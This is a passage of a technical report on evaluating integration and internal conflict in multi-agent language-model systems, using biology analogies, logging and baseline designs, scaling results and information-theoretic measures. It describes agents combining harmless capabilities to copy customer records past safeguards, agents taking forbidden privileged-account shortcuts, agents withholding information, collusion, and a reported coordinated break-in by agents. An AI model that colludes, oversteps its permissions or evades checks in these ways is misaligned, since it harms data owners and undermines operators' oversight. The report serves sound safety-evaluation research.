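# Measuring integration and internal conflict in systems of language-model agents

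## What it means for a group of language-model agents to act as one

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, with its own context and tools, so that it can choose actions toward a task. The context is the text available to the model at a given step, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the output of its tools. At each step, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out (by running a command or sending a message, for example) and adds the result to the context. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. An agent chooses its own next step, which makes it more adaptable than a workflow and harder to predict.

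A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages can affect one another. A company might build one for an ordinary task such as hiring, where an agent in the personnel department may have to deal with one agent that sets up accounts and another that runs payroll. An evaluator, someone who tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies, then has to decide whether a test result belongs to one agent, a few of them or the whole system. The unit of evaluation is whatever the result belongs to, which is easy to identify when testing a single chatbot.

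### How developers connect agents

The most commonly described arrangement has a coordinator and subagents. The coordinator divides the task into parts, assigns them to the subagents and combines the results. Subagents generally do not see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a bad decision by the coordinator affects all the work that depends on it.

Other systems have no central coordinator. Agents work as peers, posting findings to a shared message board, reading each other's posts and taking on whatever needs doing. Sometimes the peers share one high-level goal. In other systems, each agent has its own standing job, such as inventory or logistics, and contacts the others only when their work overlaps. These agents have goals suited to their own domains, which don't necessarily serve the interests of the whole system.

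Developers also run isolated copies of a model, starting it many times on the same task with no channel between the runs. These copies become a multi-agent system only when something one of them does can reach another, for instance through a shared disk. Even without a channel they can look coordinated, because copies with the same weights and the same prompt tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues list "monoculture collapse" among their failure modes, meaning that agents with similar underlying models break down on the same inputs. If twenty copies all attack the same file, they may have conspired or they may have acted independently.

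The wiring diagram shows which agents are set up to communicate, but not whether subagents do what the coordinator asks or whether supposedly isolated copies have found a way to reach each other.

### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, on which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A system that fails a test may therefore lack the capability, or may have it and not have used it. For a group, it is also unclear whether the system has "tried" if two agents work on the task and another refuses.

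A propensity evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a good example. Single agents performed seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent must submit a training job before a deadline, and it can either follow the official procedure or use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Each task had eight variants, which differed in such things as the stakes, the monitoring and whether the official procedure worked. Five of the eight explicitly forbade the shortcut. Ten models attempted every variant of every task three times, and they took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%). Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline variant, while telling the agent that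 success was critical had no comparable effect. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the 86 cases.

A propensity is a rate over some set of circumstances, and it can change a good deal when the circumstances change. Propensity measurement is also newer than capability measurement. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a formal model that would do for propensities what ability and difficulty do in standard testing theory, and proposes one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on that model. The tester uses system prompts to push the subject along a scale from −3 to +3, compares its responses with an interval [*b*<sub>l</sub>, *b*<sub>u</sub>] attached to each test item, and estimates the subject's position *θ*. This approach assumes that the tester knows what the subject is, which is easy to establish for a single model or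 agent.

### Three agents and one harmful task

Suppose a company runs three coding agents, and an evaluator sets up a dummy server to test whether they would copy customer records off it. The first agent can find the flaw in the login code but refuses to write anything that exploits it. The second writes working code to almost any specification but never finds the flaw. The third has permission to run code on the server but declines any request that mentions customer records. The evaluator gives each agent the task alone twenty times, and none of them ever succeeds.

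Then the evaluator connects them through a message board and runs the task twenty more times. In twelve of these runs, the first agent posts a bug report with the steps that trigger the flaw, and the second turns the report into an automated test. The third runs the test, as it runs every test, and this writes the customer records to a log file that anyone can read.

The numbers are invented, but the worry extends beyond this example. One danger of multi-agent systems listed in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is that agents could combine individually harmless capabilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

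The score of twelve out of twenty is a capability result for the three agents together with the board. The evaluator would also have to test the agents in pairs before claiming that the task needs all three. Each agent's score of zero is still accurate for that agent alone, but it doesn't show what the system the company has deployed can do.

The score is much harder to interpret as a propensity result, because quite different transcripts could lie behind it. Perhaps the first agent wrote its bug report so that the others would finish what it would not do itself, in which case the tendency belongs to the first agent, which used the other two as tools. Perhaps all three discussed the records openly and split the job into innocent-looking pieces, which is a good reason to treat them as one adversary. Or perhaps no message in any run mentions the records, each agent did its routine work, and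 the harm came from their combined actions. Retraining the first agent would help in the first case but do little in the last, where the company needs a check on what passes between agents.

Reid and colleagues warn that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities and agent governance from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. Neither piece of practitioner guidance gives evaluators a way to decide what the combined result describes.

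### Cooperation and conflict as separate axes

A single scale from "many agents" to "one agent" may not be enough to describe groups. Biologists had a similar problem with organisms, and two of them proposed an answer that is useful here.

In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann observe that every organism descends from a group of simpler units, as when genes gathered into cells and cells into bodies. They propose that such a group is an organism when its parts cooperate almost unanimously and are nearly free of conflict. The parts don't have to be physically joined, genetically similar or even members of the same species. A honeybee colony therefore qualifies, although its bees fly about separately.

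For evaluators, the important step is treating cooperation and conflict as separate axes. Strassmann gave the reason in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release: "the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict. It's absence of cooperation." Units that ignore each other neither cooperate nor fight, while units that depend heavily on each other may do plenty of both. Combining high or low cooperation with high or low conflict gives four kinds of group, which the table lists with rough counterparts among agents.

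| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organisms: a honeybee colony. *Agents: a coordinator and subagents that work reliably on one task* | Societies: a human city. *Agents: departmental agents that trade work and compete for one computing budget* |
| **Little cooperation** | Simple groups: a clone of aphids. *Agents: isolated copies of one model* | Competitors: lions and gazelles. *Agents: rival bidders with no joint work* |

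The city shows why cooperation and conflict need separate scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Biological Individuals* describes the two biologists' charts, which place a human city slightly higher than a honeybee colony on cooperation, but well toward the high-conflict end. The charts show only relative positions. Anyone who measured only cooperation would conclude that the city is at least as much of an organism as the hive. An evaluator who counts only messages and successful handoffs between agents can likewise overestimate how far the agents act as one.

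The members of an aphid clone are genetically uniform and have little to fight about, yet they do little for each other. *What is an organism?*, a set of lecture slides by Queller and Strassmann, treats genetic similarity and mutual dependence as explanations of why units might cooperate, but places groups on the chart by what the units actually do. Similarly, shared weights or a shared reward are reasons to expect harmony among agents, but an evaluator still has to check how the agents behave.

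Interaction alone is not cooperation. *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) gives the example of the malaria parasite, whose physiology is entangled with its host's in many ways while each works to thwart the other. Similarly, when two agents keep overwriting each other's files, each agent's actions depend strongly on the other's, but the two are not cooperating.

In software, the first axis becomes integration, the degree to which the components' behaviour depends on one another and serves a common end. The second becomes internal conflict, the degree to which components act against one another or against that end. The analogy with biology is weak in one respect, because biologists can measure help and harm by their effect on reproduction, while agents have no equivalent measure and the evaluator has to choose one. The evaluator can use the nominal objective,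 which is whatever the designer or operator assigned, or the goal that the group's own choices suggest. These can differ, and the difference is often worth studying.

A group's place on the chart can also change. *Contextual organismality* objects that assigning a group a single point treats it as more or less static, when ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve its unity. The same should hold for agents that share work until the computing budget runs short. *The social organism*, a later paper by the same two biologists, also allows that some conflict may remain inside an organism. Whether a group is one unit or several is therefore a matter of degree, and the answer should state the conditions under which it holds.

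### Performance, unity and obedience

An evaluator should separately assess how well the system performs, how unified its agents are (much integration, little internal conflict), and whether they obey the operator. Inferring unity from good performance, or control from apparent unity, fails often enough to justify assessing each one separately.

A group's performance can improve without any unity among its agents. If a developer runs isolated copies of a model and takes a majority vote, the vote can cancel individual errors and raise the score, even though the copies never cooperate. Unity can also make performance worse. Reid and colleagues describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them and arrive at a confident, false consensus. Such a group may be very well integrated even though its answer is wrong.

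Even a single agent can complete a task while disobeying its instructions, so Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded task completion and use of the shortcut as separate labels. An agent could finish the job by the official route, finish it by the shortcut, or take the shortcut and still fail. Two of their variants permitted the shortcut, so taking it there broke no rule. An evaluator therefore needs both the instructions and the logs to judge whether an agent obeyed.

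The most important distinction for safety is between unity and obedience. A united group can pursue a goal that its operator forbids, and its unity then makes it more dangerous because the agents divide the work and don't get in each other's way. Agents have already coordinated on acts outside their instructions. According to the evaluation group METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in breaking into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

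In a more ordinary case, every agent obeys its instructions but the group does not act as one. A finance agent told to cut spending and an engineering agent told to ship quickly may each follow their instructions exactly and still keep undoing each other's work. Reid and colleagues note that mixed motives of this kind arise even when one organisation governs every agent.

Internal conflict can therefore be desirable. Suppose the third coding agent had read the bug report, realized what it would lead to, and alerted a human. It would have defected from the other two agents, but it would have been the only one behaving as the operator wanted. An evaluator who counts all conflict as a fault would penalize the system for this defection, even though it was the only safeguard that worked.

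### What there is to measure

The main surveys of the field offer no official measure of unity or conflict. In 2025 Reid and colleagues found no established standards for governing multi-agent systems of this kind. A year later Singapore AISI reported activity in several jurisdictions under the heading of "multi-agent stability", which it counts among the newest principles in agent governance. It lists threats there (cascading failures, deadlock, collusion) and protective practices such as limits on how far one fault can spread. It also cites Amazon's cloud division, which measures communication patterns, coordination efficiency and handoff accuracy in its own deployments. These are one company's measures, and they concern how well agents work together more than whether they act as one.

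NIST, the American standards agency, runs an initiative on AI agents whose stated pillars are voluntary guidelines, protocols, and research into areas such as authentication, identity and security evaluation. Jesse Dunietz, who leads its engagement on AI standards, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" measurement and evaluation for the older, predictive systems. For now, evaluators have to assemble their own measurement tools, mostly from research papers.

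Four kinds of measurement are relevant to the decision. Measures of coordination use records of behaviour to estimate how far the agents' actions depend on one another, beyond what a common prompt or model would produce. Tests for a common goal test whether one objective explains the group's choices better than several separate ones do. They rest on the idea, formalised by Jørgensen and colleagues, that a group is one agent when treating it as one predicts its behaviour. With measures of defection and collusion, evaluators look for agents that gain at the group's expense and for subgroups that work together toward an end the operator did not set. Evaluators with access to the models' internals can also measure shared representation, to examine what information the agents have in common and what information is present only in the agents taken together.

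## Choosing the boundary, the records and the comparison systems

Before measuring anything, an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the system, what to record while it runs, and which other systems to compare it with. If two agents coordinate through a shared file and nobody records the file, their agreement will look like coincidence. Without a comparison system, the evaluator can't tell whether a high score reflects only the extra computing power that several agents use.

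### Drawing the boundary

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system as a set of agents, the environment they share, the pattern of communication between them, and an orchestration policy. The policy covers how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule a subagent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops. This definition makes a good checklist for an evaluator because the parts that are easiest to overlook are those other than the agents, such as the script that restarts a crashed agent, the database where agents leave notes, and the code that picks one answer from several.

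One way to draw the boundary is around a deployment, meaning everything the developer runs, updates and shuts down together. The developer's documentation usually lists these parts, and they are the ones the developer can change after a bad result. However, a deployment may contain agents that never affect each other, and its agents may interact with another company's agents.

The evaluator can also draw the boundary by communication, including any component whose output can reach another during the task through messages, shared files or shared accounts. Without a cutoff, this boundary would include most of the internet for any agent with a web browser. A reasonable cutoff is to include a channel only if information passed through it during the test and another component then used that information.

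In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, Yoav Goldberg (2024) proposed a stricter criterion, based on private state. He thinks that many systems described as multi-agent are single agents with several modes of operation. A component counts as a separate agent only if it has a state that other agents cannot observe, that persists between calls and that affects what the component does next. His example is a coder that repeatedly shows its work to a verifier. The verifier is a second agent if it remembers its earlier comments and takes them into account, but it is just a function that the coder calls if it starts afresh each time and sees only the current code. On this view, components do not become separate agents by having different prompts, tools or underlying models, or by running in parallel. Two identical copies of a model can be two agents as long as each keeps its own private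 history.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, makes the same general complaint, arguing that many of these systems lack characteristics such as autonomy and social interaction.

A component with private state can carry a plan from one call to the next without the plan appearing anywhere else. If a component has no private state, an evaluator can test it by replaying single calls. To find out whether a component has private state, the evaluator can erase its history between calls and see whether the system behaves differently. This check is useful even when an agent appears to have a memory, because some chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. A model hosting a game of Hangman, for example, may "choose" a word and have no record of it by the next guess.

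The three boundaries can differ. Take the three coding agents from earlier, which together copied customer records off a dummy server, and suppose that the one that runs the tests starts afresh on every call. The deployment boundary includes the three agents, their message board and the server's test runner. The communication boundary also includes any program that reads the log file where the records ended up. Under the private-state boundary, the system has two agents and a tool, because the test-running agent keeps nothing between calls. An evaluator who left out that tool would miss the dangerous capability, since nothing else has permission to run code on the server.

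For a capability evaluation, it's safest to use the widest boundary that the logs support. Private state is more useful for deciding how many agents are inside that boundary and whose tendencies to study. The evaluator should state the boundary alongside the result.

### Records to keep

Most of the measures later in this report use logs, and an evaluator often can't reconstruct a missing log. The table lists the main records and what they are for.

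| Record | What to store | Measures that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every tool call and its result, refusals, and the options open to the agent | Coordination; common goal; defection |
| Messages | Text, sender, recipients, time sent and time read | Coordination; collusion |
| Shared files | Every version, with who wrote and who read it | Coordination without messages; agents undoing each other's work |
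| Outcomes | The score or reward for each agent and for the group | Common goal; defection |
| Reasoning text | The text a model writes before acting, where available | Clues to why an agent defected or colluded |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it processes text, with the text that produced them | Shared representation |

Every entry needs a timestamp and an agent identity. The identity should distinguish two copies of the same model and show when an agent has restarted with an empty memory.

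One central logger should number the events in order and record what was in each agent's context when it acted. An evaluator who knows only when a message was sent might conclude that an agent ignored it, when the agent had not yet read it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers, in which each machine has only local information and there is no common clock. Agents that work at the same time may act on outdated information or overwrite each other's progress.

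The final state of a shared file is not enough either, because a finished program may not show that two agents spent an hour replacing each other's code. Mieczkowski and colleagues treat file conflicts, rewrites and failed intermediate tests as signs of conflict, and messages and idle rounds as signs of overhead.

A test for a common goal has to compare what an agent chose with what it could have chosen, so it needs a record of the agent's options, which is easy to forget. Reasoning text can suggest a motive but may omit things that influenced the action. Recording activations requires access to the model's internals. When storing them during the run is impractical, an evaluator with the model's weights can often recompute them later from logs that contain the exact text and model version.

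The evaluator should also record many runs of the same task, partly because later tests shuffle records between runs to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance.

### Three comparison systems

The most important comparison is with a single agent that has the same total compute. Developers usually count compute in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* attributes many of the improvements from multi-agent systems to the extra tokens they use. For example, the multi-agent version of Claude Research uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. If a single agent with the same budget matches the group, the extra compute is enough to explain the group's score. The single agent should also have every tool and permission that the group has, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in access.

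Equal compute does not mean equal time. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with twenty subtasks each, and compared their speed with Amdahl's law, a classic result about parallel computing. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. Five agents can therefore work up to 3.6 times as fast when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% is. The teams did gain most on the highly parallel projects, although overall they fell short of the limit even there. A group that is no better than one agent per token can thus still be more dangerous if the task has a deadline, such as a break-in that must finish before someone changes a password.

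The next comparison is the same agents without communication. The evaluator keeps the number of agents, their prompts, their tools and the total budget the same, but closes every channel between them, including shared files. The evaluator can do this without changing the agents' instructions by giving each agent a private copy of the message board, where it can post but no other agent sees the posts. If the score stays the same, the group benefited from having several attempts or several specialists, and communication added nothing. If the agents still make matching choices, their common model or prompt probably explains the match.

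The last comparison replaces one agent and keeps the rest of the group the same to test whether the result depends on that agent. Using a fresh copy without the original's memory tests how much its private state matters, while using a script removes the agent's choices. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* used a related method, automating one side of the agents' communication to distinguish agents that could not do the job from agents that would not cooperate. Given the same instructions to maximize the group's revenue, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible collective performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, which an evaluator who saw only the group's score might have mistaken for incompetence.

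Groups with deliberately planted conflict serve a different purpose, which is to check whether the measures themselves work.

### The scaling study by Google and MIT

The largest controlled comparison of this kind is by Kim and colleagues at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT. The version The Decoder reported on in December 2025 covered 180 configurations, meaning combinations of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 because it adds two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

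The researchers tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by the end of 2025, and kept the prompts and tools the same while changing how the agents were organized. There were five architectures:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work in isolation, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
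- **Centralized:** a coordinator directs three subagents, which report only to it.
- **Decentralized:** three peers discuss the task over several rounds and reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the subagents, which can also talk to each other to a limited extent.

The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. The table gives the single agent's average success rate, followed by the relative change for two of the group architectures.

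| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

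Decentralized groups did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all the benchmarks and group architectures, the average change was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by how well the work divides. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and the coordinator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step changes the materials available for the next. A single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary.

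#### Overhead

Kim and colleagues define overhead as the percentage increase in reasoning turns over the single agent:

*O* = (*T*<sub>group</sub> − *T*<sub>single</sub>) / *T*<sub>single</sub> × 100%

The single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Independent groups took 11.4 (58% more), decentralized groups 26.1 (263% more), centralized groups 27.7 (285% more) and hybrid groups 44.3 (515% more). Despite their extra turns, the hybrid groups succeeded on an average of 45.2% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for the single agent.

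The study may not have matched compute well. Kim and colleagues say that every system had the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they also report that the single agent achieved about three times as much success per token as the centralized groups, at almost the same success rate, which implies that the centralized groups used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the budget left out the messages between agents. The step limits also look unequal, since the single agent had ten steps and each of three peers had three rounds of three steps. If the groups got extra compute, the evidence that they fail to beat one agent on most benchmarks is even stronger, but the evidence for their gains in financial analysis is weaker. Evaluators who run this comparison should count all the tokens, including those in messages.

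#### Error amplification

The study's most quoted figure is that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralized groups, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. These are trace-level figures, estimates from the execution logs of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause. The current text of the study separates them from a task-level measure, the ratio of failure rates, which it puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent groups, the average success rates imply that 63.0% of tasks failed, against 53.4% for the single agent, a ratio of 1.18. This ratio can't be as high as 17.2, because the single agent already failed more than half the time.

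*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also warns that the figure aggregates different tasks and architectures, so it doesn't directly give the ratio of a group's probability of failure to a single agent's. For a simple case, in which *n* agents handle independent subtasks and one undetected error spoils the result, the paper shows that the group fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. If three agents each fail 10% of the time, the group fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent.

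The trace-level measure also did little to predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures, except in combination with the single agent's success rate. They assigned each architecture one value and used it for every benchmark, so we can learn little from the measure about a particular group beyond its architecture.

#### The 45% threshold

A single agent's success rate was the most robust predictor of whether adding agents would help. When that rate was above about 45%, more agents were unlikely to improve the result. This rule was correct for 94% of the pairings of a model with one of the two added benchmarks. Exceptions include WorkBench, where decentralized groups did better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The journal version describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

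The study's full predictive equation is weaker evidence. It correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer models it predicted the hybrid every time, and the hybrid was never the best. Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks for each configuration, so each result is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) supports the general finding that more agents can do worse, reporting that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

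A capability evaluation can therefore reasonably start with the single agent. If that agent already completes the dangerous task more than half the time, testing the group may not change the capability assessment much. The group's propensities could still be quite different from the single agent's.

### Collaboration gain

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a single number for comparing a group with one agent. Their collaboration gain is

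Γ = Φ<sub>M</sub> / Φ<sub>S</sub>

where Φ<sub>M</sub> is the group's performance and Φ<sub>S</sub> is the best performance that one agent can achieve with the same total resources. The evaluator chooses the resource that limits the task, such as tokens or tool calls. Fan and colleagues treat a value reliably above 1 as evidence of genuine collaboration.

Suppose five agents share a budget of 100,000 tokens per task and solve 60 tasks out of 100. A single agent with 20,000 tokens per task solves 20. The group's score is three times as high, but the group used five times the budget. So the evaluator gives one agent the full 100,000 tokens for one long attempt at each task, and it solves 40. The gain falls to 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, which still looks like an effect of collaboration.

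But one long attempt may not be the best use of the budget. The single agent could instead make five separate attempts of 20,000 tokens each and keep the best answer. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so at least one succeeds 67% of the time. The gain over this baseline is 0.60/0.67 = 0.89, so the agents would have done better working separately.

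Five agents would reach the same 67% without exchanging any messages if someone kept their best answer. That is more than three times the score of one short attempt and 1.7 times the score of the long one. A high ratio therefore can't establish integration unless the baseline is strong enough. Fan and colleagues require the single agent to use the most effective strategy available, but it's hard to know that nobody has overlooked a better one.

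The 67% figure is idealized. It assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer, which is easy in a hacking test, where one successful break-in is enough, but much harder for a financial report. It also assumes that the attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. If half the tasks are impossible for the model and it solves the others 40% of the time, a single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but at least one of five attempts succeeds only 46% of the time. The evaluator should run the repeated attempts rather than calculate their success rate.

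The scaling study has an example of the problem. Its centralized groups scored 63.1% on Finance Agent, compared with 34.9% for the single agent, a ratio of 1.81. But the independent groups, whose agents did not communicate, had a ratio of about 1.57, which is roughly 70% of the centralized groups' improvement over the single agent.

The opposite inference fails too, because a group can depend heavily on its internal communication and still be a poor way to do the job. On PlanCraft, the centralized groups scored 28.2%, half the single agent's 56.8%, so their gain was only 0.5. The independent groups scored 17.0%, so communication and a coordinator seem to have helped these agents considerably, even though a single agent did better than any of the groups.

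The ratio Γ is also undefined in some of the cases that matter most for safety. The three coding agents copied the customer records in twelve of twenty runs. If a single agent with all their tools and permissions never does so, the denominator is zero. The evaluator should then report the raw counts, twelve out of twenty against none out of twenty, and run the group again with the message board blocked. If the group then never copies the records, the capability depends on what the agents pass to each other.

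## Measuring coordination from behaviour

The simplest way to measure coordination is to count events in the logs. An evaluator can measure how often one agent repeated another's work, how long agents took to answer requests, and how many messages had any effect.

*Beyond Task Success* (ICML 2026) examined four properties of this kind in pairs of language-model agents playing the cooking game from *Collab-Overcooked* (2025). In the original game, each agent works in an isolated area with its own set of actions, so the two must communicate and exchange resources to complete a task. *Beyond Task Success* added layouts in which either agent could finish alone, so the evaluator can see whether the agents cooperate to save effort when they don't have to.

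The table lists the four properties, a way to count each one, and a way the count can mislead.

| Property | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Little redundant work | Actions that repeat what another agent has done | Checking a colleague's work also looks like repetition |
| Timely response | The delay before an agent meets a request, and requests that nobody meets | Refusing may be the right thing to do |
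| Useful signals | Messages after which the recipient does something that helps the task | The recipient might have done it anyway |
| Robustness to partner | The change in results when another model takes over one role | The new partner may just be weaker |

The study paired models from three families in both roles. Pairs with high success rates often coordinated badly, with redundant actions, late or unanswered requests, and corrections from the program that checked their moves. Results also depended strongly on which model had which role. Prompting agents to reason about their partner improved some measures but did not reliably remove the failures.

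*Who Is Helping Whom?* found a similar gap in teams of one human and one AI agent. It measures interdependence, or how much each player relies on the other's actions, using a notation that lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes. The teams showed consistently low interdependence, even though earlier work had called the agents cooperative because they earned high rewards.

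Counts like these need a carefully chosen denominator. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* defines response rate as the percentage of requests that get a truthful reply, and pipeline efficiency as the fraction of tasks an agent submits once it has all four pieces it needs. An agent with a low response rate and high pipeline efficiency can do the work but doesn't help others. The study also counts messages per completed task, which is harder to interpret because a low number can mean either efficiency or too little communication.

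Another approach is to have a language model grade the conversation. *MultiAgentBench* (2025) does this on a five-point scale, with a score of zero if the agents never communicated. Such a grader can follow the content of a discussion, but it may also give agents higher scores for sounding cooperative.

### When talking helps

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) links what agents say and plan to what then happens in the task. Each task in its games has requirements that a program can check. Enough agents must take part at the same time and in the right place, with the right tools and prerequisites. When an attempt fails, the log shows which requirement the agents missed.

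The experiments covered 36 settings, combining two games, three models, teams of three or six agents, and three communication setups. Each setting was run five times. Agents worked without communicating, took direction from a leader, or spoke in a fixed order before acting. Each run had a real-time limit, so long discussions left less time to act. The table gives the averages for GPT-5.4 in a game about gathering resources and making tools. The last column is the average shortfall in meeting prerequisites, where lower is better.

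| Team | Score | Messages | Game steps | Prerequisite shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, no communication | 809.0 | 0 | 99.8 | 0.24 |
| 3 agents, leader | 266.8 | 36.8 | 68.2 | 0.11 |
| 3 agents, fixed order | 181.6 | 26.8 | 54.2 | 0.07 |
| 6 agents, no communication | 691.4 | 0 | 68.4 | 0.17 |
| 6 agents, leader | 230.4 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 0.06 |
| 6 agents, fixed order | 34.6 | 36.6 | 21.2 | 0.00 |

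The agents that communicated made plans that fitted the prerequisites better, but they scored much lower. Lost time explains part of the drop, but the score per step also fell, from 8.22 to 3.37 for three agents speaking in a fixed order. Yang and colleagues observed that agents tended to follow whoever spoke first and were slower to move on to more valuable resources. Weaker models sometimes scored higher with a leader. Six GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 141.8 with a leader and 86.8 without one, but this difference could easily be chance, given five runs and a standard deviation of 89.

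Ranking these teams' coordination by score would give almost the opposite order from ranking it by how well their plans fitted together.

### Mutual information

Counting messages and replies can't detect coordination between agents that don't send any. Mutual information is more general because it measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the connection between them.

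Uncertainty here means entropy. If *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the entropy of *Y* minus the entropy that remains once *X* is known:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The three coding agents copied customer records in twelve of twenty runs, so the entropy of whether they copied the records is 0.97 bits. If the first agent posted its bug report in exactly those twelve runs, knowing whether it posted the report would remove all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between the report and the copying would be 0.97 bits. If the agent had posted reports in a random selection of runs, the mutual information would be close to zero.

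The time-delayed form, *I*(*X<sub>t</sub>*; *Y*<sub>*t*+ℓ</sub>), measures how well one agent's action at time *t* predicts something that happens ℓ steps later. The delay rules out influence backwards in time, but not a common cause. If two agents receive the same error message and one reacts a step sooner, its action will predict the other's even if neither has any information about the other.

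### Redundancy and synergy

Mutual information also does not distinguish agents that carry the same information from agents whose information is useful only in combination. Partial information decomposition separates the two. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the version for two sources, *A* and *B*, and a target *Y*:

*I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = Red + Un<sub>*A*</sub> + Un<sub>*B*</sub> + Syn

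Redundancy (Red) is the information about the target that each of the two sources carries by itself. Unique information (Un) is what only one of them carries, and synergy (Syn) is what they carry only together. Each source's mutual information with the target is its unique information plus the redundancy.

An evaluator can estimate three quantities from data, *I*(*A*; *Y*), *I*(*B*; *Y*) and *I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*), but the equation has four unknowns. Something has to fix one of them. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual values:

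Red = min{*I*(*A*; *Y*), *I*(*B*; *Y*)}

Two extreme cases show how this works. In one, each agent outputs a random bit, and the target is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. If you know only that *A* is 1, the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing both bits tells you the target. In the other, the agents always output the same random bit, which is also the target.

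| | *I*(*A*; *Y*) | *I*(*B*; *Y*) | *I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identical agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The XOR case also shows that synergy can occur without coordination. The two agents could be flipping coins in separate rooms, with zero mutual information between them, and the rule that combines their outputs would still produce synergy. Before treating synergy as a sign of teamwork, an evaluator has to check that the task would not produce it from unrelated behaviour.

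More than two sources produce many more terms, and calculating all of them becomes intractable at around six sources. Researchers therefore usually analyse pairs or triplets and summarize the results.

### Three measures for a group

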